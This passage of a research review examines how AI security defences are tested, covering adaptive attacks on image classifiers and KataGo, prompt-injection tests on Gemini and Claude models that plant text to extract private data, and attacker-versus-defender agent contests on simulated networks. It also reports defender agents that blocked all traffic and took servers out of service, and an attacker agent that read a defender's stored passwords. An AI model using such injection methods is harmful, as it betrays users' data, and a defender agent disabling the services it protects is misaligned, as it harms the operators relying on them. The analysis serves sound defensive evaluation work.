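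The attackers learned to devote much of their effort to FreeBSD against the rotation and to avoid it against the random schedule. This makes sense because any three consecutive steps of the rotation include FreeBSD, while the random schedule often stays among the Linux systems long enough that an attacker benefits from ignoring FreeBSD. The rotation was the better defence in short engagements but the worse one in long engagements, presumably because a long engagement gave the attacker time to build the tools it needed. Testing at only one length would not have shown that the better defence depends on how long the attacker has to adapt.

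### How researchers broke defences that had passed their tests

Much of the evidence about search comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The standard way to make one is to compute a gradient, which shows how each small change to the input affects the classifier's error, and then change the input in the direction that increases the error. Athalye and colleagues (2018) described defences that only disrupted this calculation. These defences looked strong because the usual search could no longer find the adversarial examples that still existed. Carlini and colleagues (2019) recommended checks that would expose this problem, such as trying attacks that had worked against a different model.

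Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences that came with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and broke every one, even though nearly all of the original papers had included an adaptive test. Most of the defended classifiers were no more accurate under attack than one with no defence.

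These attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only well-known tools. The original tests were weak partly because the testers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. The attack had been adapted to the earlier defence, so it was in effect a fixed attack when they ran it against the new one. One defence, for example, deliberately made the classifier's output change erratically under small changes to the input, which leaves gradient-based attacks with no useful gradient to follow, but other kinds of search don't use gradients.

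Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. If this were still true, an attacker model would be a poor substitute for a human expert, and a test that relied on one would overstate the defender's strength. Automated attackers have since adapted to many defences of language models, as the results below show, so the claim now looks too strong. An expert who studies a particular defence may still find weaknesses that a general-purpose search misses.

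Wang and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo, and these attackers beat KataGo at Go. The attackers' method also worked on other superhuman Go programs that they had not trained against. An attacker can therefore sometimes practise on one defender and use what it learns against another.

KataGo's developer then tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from the attackers' games to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the repaired versions against new attackers, made by training an earlier attacker a little further. One won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer added positions from that attacker's games too, but another new attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. The new attackers still built a large ring of stones, as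 the original ones had, but in a slightly different shape.

Both rates are well below the first attackers' 97%, so the repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. But anyone who tested the repaired program only against the old attackers would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

### Fixed and adaptive prompt injections

Most of the current data comes from language models. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper, extended the case against fixed tests to defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Google had already found a clear example of this problem in its own model.

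*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had beaten Gemini 2.0. In the test, the model handles a user's email or calendar, where the attacker has planted text meant to make the model send out private information from the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the same text has to work in many conversations.

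In a set of 1,799 prompts, attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When the search for attacks was rerun on Gemini 2.5 itself, the best new attack in the calendar scenario succeeded in 94.6% of conversations, compared with 100% for the best attack on Gemini 2.0. In the email scenario, the rates were 53.6% and 99.8%.

The 18% and the 94.6% come from different scenarios, and Google's training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the difference between the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. Still, Shi and colleagues say that without the second test they would have overestimated the model's robustness. The training did work against one type of attack, which adds strings of random-looking text, cutting that attack's success rate from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario and from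 74.8% to 4.2% in the email one.

Adapting to the defence did not always help the attacker. Shi and colleagues tried three automated attacks against eight defences added to Gemini 2.0, and compared attacks optimized with the defence in place to attacks optimized without it. The adaptive version did worse in eight of the 24 pairings. They suspect that some defences disrupted the attacks' search without removing the weakness, much as the image defences of 2018 had done.

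#### What the average gap hides

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, from June 2026, letting the attackers adapt nearly doubled the average worst-case success rate, to 41.8% with Qwen3-4B and 23.9% with Llama-3.1-8B. That average covers seven defences, which behaved very differently. Each figure in the table is the rate for the most successful of five fixed or six adaptive attacks:

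| Defence | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, fixed | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 35.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 20.0% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

Sandwiching puts trusted reminders before and after any text the model retrieves. PIGuard is a separate filter that looks for text resembling known injections. MetaSecAlign trains the model itself to ignore instructions in retrieved text. RETA, which the paper proposes in addition to the seven, trains the model to check each action against the user's request.

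These figures somewhat overstate the effect of adaptation. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40, which the testers chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. The success rate would probably have risen on those cases anyway. It rose by 11 percentage points even on the undefended Qwen model.

The choice of cases probably doesn't explain why attacks on PIGuard succeeded so much more often when they were adaptive. A single fixed attack beat the undefended Qwen model in 46% of the 420 cases, so keeping only the vulnerable cases should roughly double PIGuard's 5.7%, to perhaps 12%. The adaptive attackers reached 50%, nearly as much as with no defence. On both models, PIGuard did far better than Sandwiching against fixed attacks but clearly worse against adaptive ones. This difference is large, but the smaller ones in the table mean little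 because each of the 40 cases is worth 2.5 percentage points.

An attacker who can reword injections can easily evade a filter that recognizes known ones. RETA decides based on the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite, and its performance fell very little when the attackers adapted. If that result holds up, premise 2 is true of some defences much more than others. But RETA's designers also ran the test, and their attackers had small budgets. The four with a stated query limit could query the defender 80 to 260 times per case.

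Those budgets also affect the comparison between search and training. The most successful attacker against all seven older defences, on both models, was a search limited to 200 queries per case. It kept a population of candidate attacks, and a second model graded each failed attack from 0 to 10 by how close it came to succeeding. The search beat three attackers that updated their own weights, including one allowed 260 queries. Training probably needs many more attempts than this before it works well, as it did in Go.

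#### Results on the newest models

The best current models resist prompt injection far better than these small ones, and they have improved quickly. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on the model while it operated a computer's graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and the later test of Opus 5 also used 14 scenarios. If the scenarios are the same, the attacker succeeded in 11 of them in February and one in July.

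For coding, the improvement is harder to interpret. The attacker broke 23 of the 40 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.8 and 13 against Opus 5, but it had been trained against an earlier set of models, which Anthropic does not name. Google's reassuring 18% came from a test with a similar design. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might break more than 13.

Results also vary between settings for the same model. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had done about equally well in coding. In a browser test with ten attempts per scenario and no added safeguards, however, attacks succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios against Mythos 5 but only 9 against Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no browser attack succeeded against either model.

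### From prompt injection to networks

The discussion so far concerns planted text, and defending a network is a partly different job. How much the difference matters depends on what the attacker can see and how often it can try.

The use of feedback in prompt-injection attacks carries over well to intrusions. An intruder can tell whether a password worked or a connection closed, and because an intrusion has many steps, it also learns how far it got. Designers of prompt-injection attacks had to work to get a similar measure of progress. Shi and colleagues found that recording only success or failure gave them too little information to guide their search, so they measured how close the model's response came to the one they wanted.

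The advantage of easy retries carries over only in part to a monitored network, where each failed attempt can expose the attacker. Suppose each failure carries a 5% chance that the defender notices and permanently shuts the attacker out. An attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt and up to 100 attempts will then succeed 29% of the time, compared with 87% if there were no risk of detection. If the chance of being noticed is 20%, the success rate falls to 9%. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own tests, which it calls deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection with each attempt. A defender may also change its configuration after an attempt, which makes what the attacker has learned less useful.

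However, an attacker doesn't have to practise on the real target. The attacks on Gemini took thousands of queries to develop, but the search used invented conversations. The resulting text then had to work on new conversations in a single attempt, so a limit on retries would not have stopped the attacks. Developing a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

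Practising an intrusion is harder, because the attacker needs a realistic copy of the network as well as of the defender. Attackers who know little about the network will learn less from practice, and some of what they learn will be wrong. But many organizations run the same software, and if they also run the same defender model, one attacker can try an intrusion once against each of them. Each operator would see only one failed attempt, while the attacker could learn from all the attempts.

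## What counts as a successful defence

So far, a defence has counted as a failure if the attacker reached its goal. Testers also measure availability, the share of time or checks in which the protected service works for its legitimate users. Without this second measure, a defender model could succeed by disconnecting every server, which would stop any intruder but leave users with nothing to use. How testers combine the two measures can affect which side appears to win.

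### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven automated systems, which were program-analysis tools rather than language models, competed without human help. Each ran its own copies of the same small network programs, which contained deliberate flaws. In every round, a system could submit attacks on its rivals' copies and patched replacements for its own.

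Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe the scoring rule, which they helped to design. For each program in each round, a system earned

availability × security × evaluation.

The scoring rule multiplied three terms, availability, security and evaluation, so a program that didn't work earned nothing, however secure it was. Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two marks, one for passing functional tests and one for running about as efficiently as the original. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose copies the system exploited.

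A system that never attacked earned 2 points per round for a working, unpatched program if nobody exploited the flaw, and 1 point if somebody did. A patch that kept every attacker out but halved availability also earned 1 point. A patch that reduced availability to less than half therefore scored lower than leaving the flaw in place, even if a rival would have exploited the flaw in every round. This could happen easily, because the rule allowed only 5% extra running time or memory before deducting points, and some programs were so small that one additional page of memory could reduce availability to zero.

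Even with a perfect patch, the program scored zero for one round, while rivals could inspect the new version. Patching in advance therefore gave up 2 points to save 1 point in each later round of exploitation, and it raised the total score only if it prevented more than two such rounds. Rivals exploited only 20 of the 82 sets of programs.

*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) explains how the team misjudged this. The team expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, so its system produced patches for 78 of the 82. The system then withdrew ten that broke the program and seven that slowed it too much. Rivals exploited fewer of Shellphish's programs than of any other team's, and Shellphish captured the most flags, but it finished third. Its final score was 254,452, on a scale that multiplies the points above by 100. The team estimates that it lost about 17,000 points to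 downtime after patches. By its calculation, the same system would have scored 267,065 if it had never patched, enough for second place and another $250,000 in prize money.

A system that neither patched nor attacked would also have done well. The blogger fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, calculated from DARPA's data that it would have come third with 258,500 points. Shellphish estimated 255,678 points, also enough for third place (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish*). This estimate is lower because Shellphish assumed that once an attack had worked on any team, it would keep working on the idle system. Both calculations leave the other teams' scores unchanged, although attackers would have earned extra points from a rival that never patched.

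In the qualifying event, the same idle system would have scored zero, because the organisers attacked each program's known flaws and gave a security mark of 0 to any team that blocked none of these attacks. The organisers dropped their own attacks for the final because they expected them to stop working once teams had replaced the programs. In the final, a system got full marks for security whenever no rival had found a way in, even if it had done nothing to stop them.

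The idle system's result also depended on how good the attackers were. fuzyll's totals imply that an attack succeeded against at least one team in 259 of 1,422 combinations of program and round, or 18%. If attackers had succeeded in all 1,422, the idle system would have scored 142,200, far below every team in the final.

### Matches between copies of Claude Sonnet 4

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran a similar contest between language models. They held 23 matches on Hack The Box, a hacking-practice company whose match platform has since closed. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team ran one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. All four agents used Claude Sonnet 4 and a scaffold from Alias Robotics, which employs two of the researchers.

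Each match lasted 15 minutes, and both agents started at the same time. (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave the defender a 30-minute head start on some of their cyber ranges.) The defender had an administrator's login to its machine, while the attacker knew only its target's network address. A team earned 100 points for capturing an ordinary user's flag, 200 for the administrator's flag and up to 200 for keeping its own services running. The defenders' instructions forbade them to change passwords or block all incoming connections, both easy ways to keep an attacker out.

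Each match had two teams, which gave 46 team deployments. Attackers gained access in 13 (28.3%), and defenders patched at least one vulnerability in 25 (54.3%). In 11 (23.9%), the defender patched at least one vulnerability and kept full availability, which Balassone and colleagues call operational defence. In 7 (15.2%), the defender met both conditions and no attacker gained access, which they call complete defence.

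These aren't the only reasonable definitions. The match results they published also give the counts for three others:

| What counts as success | Machines, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defence: no intruder gained access | 33 | 71.7% |
| Defence: the defender patched something | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: full availability and no intruder, with or without a patch | 18 | 39.1% |
| Defence: a patch and at least 160 of 200 availability points | 16 | 34.8% |
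| Attack: the attacker gained access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: a patch and full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: a patch, full availability and no intruder | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders' success rate is above the attackers' 28.3% under four of these definitions and below it under two. Small changes to a definition can reverse the order. Five defenders patched something and earned between 167 and 175 of the 200 availability points. Counting them as successes raises operational defence from 11 machines to 16, above the attackers' 13.

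#### Availability as a threshold or a price

Operational defence requires full availability, so a defender with 171 availability points fails just as one with none does. Under the scoring rules of the two contests, downtime instead only lowered the score. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, being exploited lowered it as much as losing half of a program's availability. On Hack The Box, a user's flag was worth half of the availability points. One match there ended in a draw because one team captured such a flag but lost 100 availability points, while its opponent did neither.

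A tester can also check only whether the service works at the end. *RvB* (2026) describes a game in which one agent reports vulnerabilities and another repairs them. After a repair, the defending agent restarts the service to check that it works and the vulnerability is gone. If the repair fails, the agent may retry up to three times. A short outage during the repair doesn't count against the agent, but on Hack The Box it would have lost points for one. Ignoring the outage may be reasonable for an internal archive, but not for a hospital system that staff need constantly.

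Low availability isn't always the defender's fault either. Price and colleagues report that one team in the Cyber Grand Challenge wrote attacks that, after scoring, tied up a rival's processor, which could slow the rival's other programs. Price and colleagues didn't measure whether this changed the results. Balassone and colleagues banned attacks meant to cut off service, and they found that defenders often caused outages by changing settings unrelated to a vulnerability. But in two of their matches, all four machines lost availability although the results list no patch and no intrusion, so working patches and successful attacks can't explain every outage.

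#### What decided the matches

Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, and in nine of these neither team captured a flag and both kept full availability. Differences in availability decided ten of the other eleven matches, and a captured flag decided one. Balassone and colleagues attribute three wins to captured flags, but in two of those both teams captured a user's flag, so availability decided the winner.

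In six of the decisive matches, no attacker gained access, and the team that lost less availability won. In another, the only attacker to break in was on the losing team. Wins and losses therefore mainly reflect which defender disrupted its own services less.

The points also missed some successful attacks, since seven of the 13 intrusions didn't lead to a flag and so earned nothing. Balassone and colleagues calculate that if each of those seven had produced a user's flag, 15 matches would have been decisive instead of 11. They suggest that 15 minutes was often too short to complete an attack. The attackers also had trouble setting up remote connections, and people had to suggest alternatives, which took more time. The attackers' low success rate was thus partly due to the time limit and the scaffold rather than the defence.

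### What the matches can establish

The patching rate and the attackers' success rate are separate measures. A defender could patch a machine that nobody was attacking, and the defenders here had administrator access from the start. Patching may also be the easier task for current models. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) cites another test, BountyBench, in which frontier agents were notably better at patching than at exploitation.

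A defender that patches a flaw has not necessarily secured its machine, because the attacker may use a different one. Attackers entered 8 of the 25 machines with a patch (32%) and 5 of the 21 without one (24%). Patching probably didn't make the machines less safe. Some attackers may have got in before the patch, and a machine whose flaws are easy for a defender to find may also be easy to attack.

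Complete defence comes closer to what an operator wants, but it also credits a defender whose attacker failed on its own. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge this. Of the 18 machines that kept full availability and had no intruder, 11 had no patch. Some of those defenders may have hindered the attacker in other ways, but many of the attackers probably failed on their own. Attackers may also have failed on their own against some of the seven patched machines.

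When Claude Sonnet 4 plays both sides, a difference in performance between the two roles can't be due to one side having a stronger model. But the results apply only to that model playing itself, with one scaffold. Against a stronger attacker, the number of complete defences would probably fall, while the number of patches might hardly change. The patching rate is therefore the least informative of these measures for predicting how a defender will cope with such an attacker.

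#### No significant difference

Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between the attackers' 13 successes and either the 11 operational defences or the 7 complete ones, which they interpret as "near-parity". For complete defence, the p-value was 0.21, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about a fifth of the time if the true rates were equal. The gap may still be real, since with so few matches their confidence interval for it runs from a defenders' lead of about 4 percentage points to an attackers' lead of about 30.

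Later accounts make stronger claims from the same data. In a shorter version of *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) describe their results as "refuting theoretical claims about offensive AI advantage". The data are compatible with a large advantage for attackers, so they can't refute such claims. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) calls the result "an equilibrium" and says that defenders patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, but that figure is the share of deployments in which they patched at least one vulnerability. Nobody can calculate the share of vulnerabilities patched, because Hack The Box doesn't disclose how many each machine has.

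#### Whether the 46 results are independent

Only the comparison between the 25 patches and the 13 intrusions showed a significant advantage for either side (p = 0.019). Balassone and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which treats every result as independent, although the two teams in a match shared a machine and a time window. They argue that the test is conservative because one that accounted for the pairing would strengthen any significant difference.

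Attack and defence share a machine in each match, but the numbers of intrusions and patches were only weakly correlated (about 0.13). Comparing the two rates within each match therefore does little to make a real difference easier to detect. It would help more if some machines were easy both to break into and to patch, because the comparison would then remove that variation.

The two teams in a match had the same patching result in 16 of the 23 matches and the same access result in 18, compared with about 12 and 14 expected by chance. Counting the 46 deployments as separate observations can therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the two teams always had the same result, there would be only 23 separate observations, each counted twice.

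The published results allow a test that treats each match as one observation. Its p-value is the probability of a gap of at least 12 between patches and intrusions if the two counts in each match were equally likely to be swapped or not. Accounting for the pairing in this way raises the p-value from 0.019 to 0.049, which makes the result weaker.

Some machines also appeared in more than one match. The results table lists four of them twice, and three of those account for 12 of the 25 patches. Counting all results from one machine as a single observation gives a p-value of 0.13. Claude Sonnet 4 may well be better at patching than at breaking in, as the BountyBench result suggests, but these matches are only weak evidence of that.

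## Separating the defender's contribution from everything else

Some defenders on Hack The Box got credit for a complete defence when the attacker may have failed on its own. Nobody can say how often this happened, because every machine in those matches had a defender. An undefended baseline, in which the same attacker targets the same system with no defender model, would help measure the defender's contribution, which is the difference between the results of the defended and undefended runs.

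Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran such baselines for *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026). The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that Alias Robotics makes for customers who can't send their data to an outside provider.

The first tests used two MHBench networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30. Each machine held a flag, and the attacker had 60 minutes. The researchers tried three defender setups: a single defender on one machine along a likely route of attack, a separate defender on every machine, and one central defender with administrator access to the whole network.

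The later tests used two ranges from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for military and government clients. Here the score was the number of machines the attacker fully controlled. Besides its 30-minute head start, the defender had a map of the network and administrator passwords, while the attacker had to discover the layout.

### Credit for flags the attacker never reached

With no defender on the 30-machine network, the attacker captured 20 of the 30 flags. It never found the way to the database servers, which held the other ten. The paper measures a defender's success as the share of all flags that the attacker failed to capture, so having no defender would score 10/30, or 33%.

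If the attacker captures b flags without a defender and x flags with one, the share that the defender prevented is (b − x)/b. The two measures give very different results:

| Defender's position (30 machines) | Flags captured | Published score | Reduction from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defender | 20 | none given | 0% |
| One web server | 18 | 40% | 10% |
| One database server | 20 | 33% | 0% |
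| One employee's machine (Opus 4.6) | 21 | 30% | −5% |
| One employee's machine (alias2-mini) | 20 | 33% | 0% |
| Every machine, or central | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The defender on the database server scored 33%, although the attacker never reached that machine. The −5% reflects a single extra flag and is probably due to chance.

Even the 10% involved taking a web server out of service. The defender on that server blocked all traffic before allowing any exceptions, which made the server unreachable and locked the defender out too. The attacker could no longer reach the server or one employee's machine, which saved two flags. The attacker got in through the other nine web servers, which had the same flaw.

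The time to the first flag is also hard to interpret. It was 22 minutes without a defender, 26 minutes with Opus defending the database server, and 51 minutes with alias2-mini defending it. Since neither defender was on the attacker's route, the extra time almost certainly comes from variation between runs.

On the six-machine network, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender, so the two measures give the same result. A single defender on one web server saved two of the six flags (33%), and the attacker entered through a second server with the same flaw.

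### How defenders got the attacker to zero

The attacker captured no flags on either network when there was a defender on every machine or one central defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that, on the larger network, the defenders blocked traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. The defenders had been instructed to keep the services running, but they still scored 100% because the score counted only flags. They would have scored zero while the servers were down under a rule that multiplies security by availability, as in the Cyber Grand Challenge.

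This also weakens the comparison between the two defender models. Although alias2-mini had failed as an attacker on MHBench, it matched Opus as a defender in every test that ended with zero flags. A short script could block all traffic, so a tie on that task is weak evidence that the smaller model can defend a network that people are using.

Central defence with Opus also cost only $1.31 in model fees on the 30-machine network, compared with $63 for an Opus defender on every machine. The $1.31 doesn't account for the lost service.

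### Two professional ranges

The enterprise range imitates a technology company's network. The military range contains a healthcare provider and a government agency, each with its own firewalls and user accounts. These are the sessions that the paper lists:

| Range | Defender | Session length | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 5h04m | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | None | 4h11m | 11 of 13 |
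| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12h09m | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4h45m | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | 4h10m | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None | 11h24m | 8 of 15 |
| Military | None | 10h05m | 3 of 15 |
| Military | None | 22h18m | 16 (one or more outside the original 15) |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6h53m | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4h39m | 0 of 15 |

#### The enterprise range

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the Opus defender with cutting the number of compromised machines from 11 to 6 and tripling the time to compromise from 4h11m to 12h09m. Both comparisons use the better of the attacker's two undefended sessions. In the other, the attacker also compromised only 6 machines, partly because some workstations crashed. Depending on the baseline session, the defender prevented either 45% of the compromises or none.

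The 12h09m is the length of the whole session. Against Opus, the attacker copied the stored passwords for the entire domain (the centrally managed group of accounts and machines) after about 4.5 hours, compared with 1h44m against alias2-mini. Opus seems to have delayed the attacker, but the delay was probably shorter than the session lengths suggest.

The Opus defender had changed every password in the domain, which forced the attacker to look for the new ones. But it left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, and that system had recorded the commands that set the new passwords. The attacker logged in, read an administrator's new password and took over the domain.

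alias2-mini noticed suspicious connections after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus, and it removed malware from an earlier intrusion that Opus had left in place. But it changed no passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out. By then the attacker already had the domain's passwords, so the lockout probably made little difference. The attacker took as many machines as in its better undefended session, which means that faster detection saved nothing.

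#### The military range

Neither defender lost a machine on the military range. Opus removed existing malware and tightened the firewalls, then detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. alias2-mini put its blocking rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, and monitored the internal network while the attack was happening at the outer edge. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute alias2-mini's result mainly to protections already in the range, such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

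The alias2-mini session was therefore close to an undefended one, and the attacker still made no progress. This makes the Opus result harder to interpret, because the attacker might have failed against Opus even if Opus had done nothing.

The attacker also had less time against the defenders. It needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the undefended range, but had less than seven hours against either defender. Its first undefended session is a fairer comparison for the alias2-mini run. That session lasted 4h10m, and the attacker took only three machines. The testers ended the defended sessions because the attacker had stopped making progress, so more time might not have helped. But the attacker had also stalled in undefended sessions before succeeding.

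#### What the headline figure leaves out

The paper's summary says that defenders reduced attacker success "to 0–55%". The 55% appears to come from the enterprise range, where the attacker took 6 machines with Opus defending and 11 with no defender. The summary's figures omit the defenders' weaker results. On one web server, the attacker still captured 90% of its baseline flags against the defender. On the enterprise range, it took as many machines from alias2-mini as it had in the better of its undefended sessions.

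Single runs can't establish an effect of this size. Suppose a tester does m undefended and n defended runs, and the defender has no effect. If there are no ties and every ordering is equally likely, every defended run will beat every undefended run with probability m!n!/(m + n)!. That probability is 1/3 with two undefended runs and one defended run, 1/20 with three of each, and 1/70 with four of each. The runs also have to be comparable, with the same time limit and an attacker that starts with the same knowledge.

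### Twenty more runs on the same ranges

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) provides a later and larger sample of defended runs. The researchers told Opus 4.6 to imitate five state-linked hacking groups. Each imitation attacked each of the two ranges twice, once with Opus defending and once with alias2-mini defending, for a total of 20 runs. The attacker had about five and a half hours in each run.

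Balassone and colleagues classify all ten enterprise runs as compromises and all ten military runs as successful defences or stalemates. They conclude that the layout of the network was the "sole determinant of strategic outcome". But the number of machines lost on the enterprise range also depended on the defender:

| Imitated group | Machines lost by Opus 4.6 | Machines lost by alias2-mini |
|---|---|---|
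| APT28 | 6 | 12 |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 |
| APT44 | 2 | 10 |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 4.6 | 9.8 |

Opus lost fewer machines in all five comparisons. If the two defenders were equally good, one or the other would come out ahead in all five only 1 time in 16. The difference is therefore suggestive, and it doesn't show up when outcomes are recorded only as compromise or defence.

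The verdicts are not quite consistent. Under the stated rule, a compromise requires control of the domain or at least three machines, while a defence allows the loss of at most one machine. In two runs, the attacker took two machines but not the domain, which meets neither definition. Balassone and colleagues counted the run on the enterprise range as a compromise and the run on the military range as a marginal defence, because the attacker broke in after the defender's session ended.

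Every run had a defender by design, so the results only compare the defenders with each other. Opus lost about five fewer machines on average than alias2-mini, but alias2-mini may have saved none. The earlier undefended sessions, in which 6 and 11 machines were lost, are only a rough guide to losses without a defender because the attacker had different instructions.

### Harm done by the defender

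A defender's contribution can also be negative, when it makes an attack easier. In one run in *Synthetic APTs*, Opus hardened some workstations with a script that left behind a readable password, which the attacker found and used. In another run, the defender's overly aggressive changes caused five incidents. In three of the five enterprise runs with alias2-mini, the defender either never noticed the attacker or locked itself out.

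The defender's own access is a risk too. While developing the earlier tests, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that an attacker had read the defender's instructions on a computer the two models shared. The instructions contained administrator passwords, which the attacker used to get around the defences. The researchers then moved the models to separate machines.

Some apparent harm from the defender comes from weaknesses that the network had before the defender arrived. In eight of the ten later enterprise runs, the attacker took over Velociraptor, a tool that lets administrators run commands on many machines at once. Velociraptor was already installed, and the attacker also used it when there was no defender. A defender that fails to secure it misses a chance to improve the network's security but doesn't make it worse.

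Comparing defended and undefended runs measures only the defender's net effect. A defender that saves five machines and exposes three others has the same net effect as one that saves two and exposes none. A tester also needs the logs to find out which happened.

### When other security products are running

Most organizations already have security software, and a tester may credit the defender model with stopping attacks that the software stopped. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tried to separate the model's contribution from the software's. Their defender models chose which rules to switch on in Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that detects and blocks attacks. The product also has a component that blocks attacks on its own. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated testing tool from Horizon3.ai, where both researchers work.

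In the tests after the models had chosen their rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rules accounted for 30 of 1,624 recorded blocks (1.8%). Those of Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model from Cisco, accounted for 21 of 3,134 (0.7%). Microsoft's automatic component made all the others, thousands of blocks that a tester without this breakdown might have credited to the defender models.

These percentages are poor measures of how much each part helped. Microsoft's records show a given rule acting on a given process at most once an hour, while they include every block by the automatic component, so the percentages understate the rules' share. But one of the most-used rules fired mainly on harmless Windows activity, and the count includes those blocks too.

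The baseline also varied between tests. The automatic component made 111 blocks in one baseline test and 991 in another, two days apart and with the same settings. Alerts left over from previous tests may have contributed, because later baselines were much lower (2 and 71) after Prinos and Brush began clearing those alerts. In the last pair of tests, automatic blocks rose from 71 to 924 even though Cisco's model changed nothing and chose only to leave one protection switched off. A before-and-after comparison would have credited the model with the 853 extra blocks.

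A better comparison would run the attack with no defences, with the product alone, with the defender model alone and with both. Suppose its success rates are 80%, 30%, 40% and 25% respectively. The defender model then lowers the success rate by 40 percentage points on its own, but by only 5 when added to the product. The 5-point reduction is the relevant figure for an operator who already has the product.

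How much a defender model adds will also depend on which alerting system the operator has. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes attacker models working in a staging copy of AISI's research platform, with the same defences as the real one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. The exercise measured only detection, because it included no defender model to respond to the alerts.

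Testers can make a defender's actions easier to trace by restricting what it can do. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) lets models request only actions from a fixed list, and software checks the format of each request before carrying it out. In 18 trials of a simulated attack on a small business network, 13 requests passed the check and contained the attack, four failed the check, and in the remaining trial the model decided not to act. The check lets testers distinguish bad formatting from bad judgement, but they still need a baseline to know what the attack would have achieved if the defender had not intervened.

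### Scoring attacks that the defence blocked

Chatbot tests allow a more direct comparison. In *ACEA*, an arena described in September 2026, an attacker model tries to make a chatbot reveal invented secrets or break its rules. The defence can block the attacker's message, rewrite it or filter the chatbot's reply. When the defence blocks a message, the arena still passes the message to the chatbot and scores the reply without delivering it. The tester can therefore see how strong a blocked attack was.

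The arena also records why each attack failed. Its defence rate counts every round in which the attacker obtained nothing, while its attributed defence rate counts only those in which the defence blocked or filtered something. In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal defence had a defence rate of 100% and an attributed rate of 0%, because the chatbot refused every attack without help. Similarly, on the military range, most of the protection came from the network rather than from alias2-mini.

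The attributed rate can still give a defence too much credit. A defence that blocks every message gets 100% even if the chatbot would have refused them all. A tester can correct for this by using the undelivered replies to count only the blocked attacks that would otherwise have worked. *ACEA* uses the same idea in a separate score for the defence, which measures how much less harmful the delivered reply is than the original one. This doesn't work when the defence rewrites a message, because the chatbot then never sees the original.

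Attack success depended heavily on the choice of chatbot. Against the weakest defence, attacks succeeded in none of 30 rounds with one chatbot and in 70% with another, which ran on the small model Ministral 3B. Evaluators can measure what a defence adds only if the system behind it would sometimes fail on its own.

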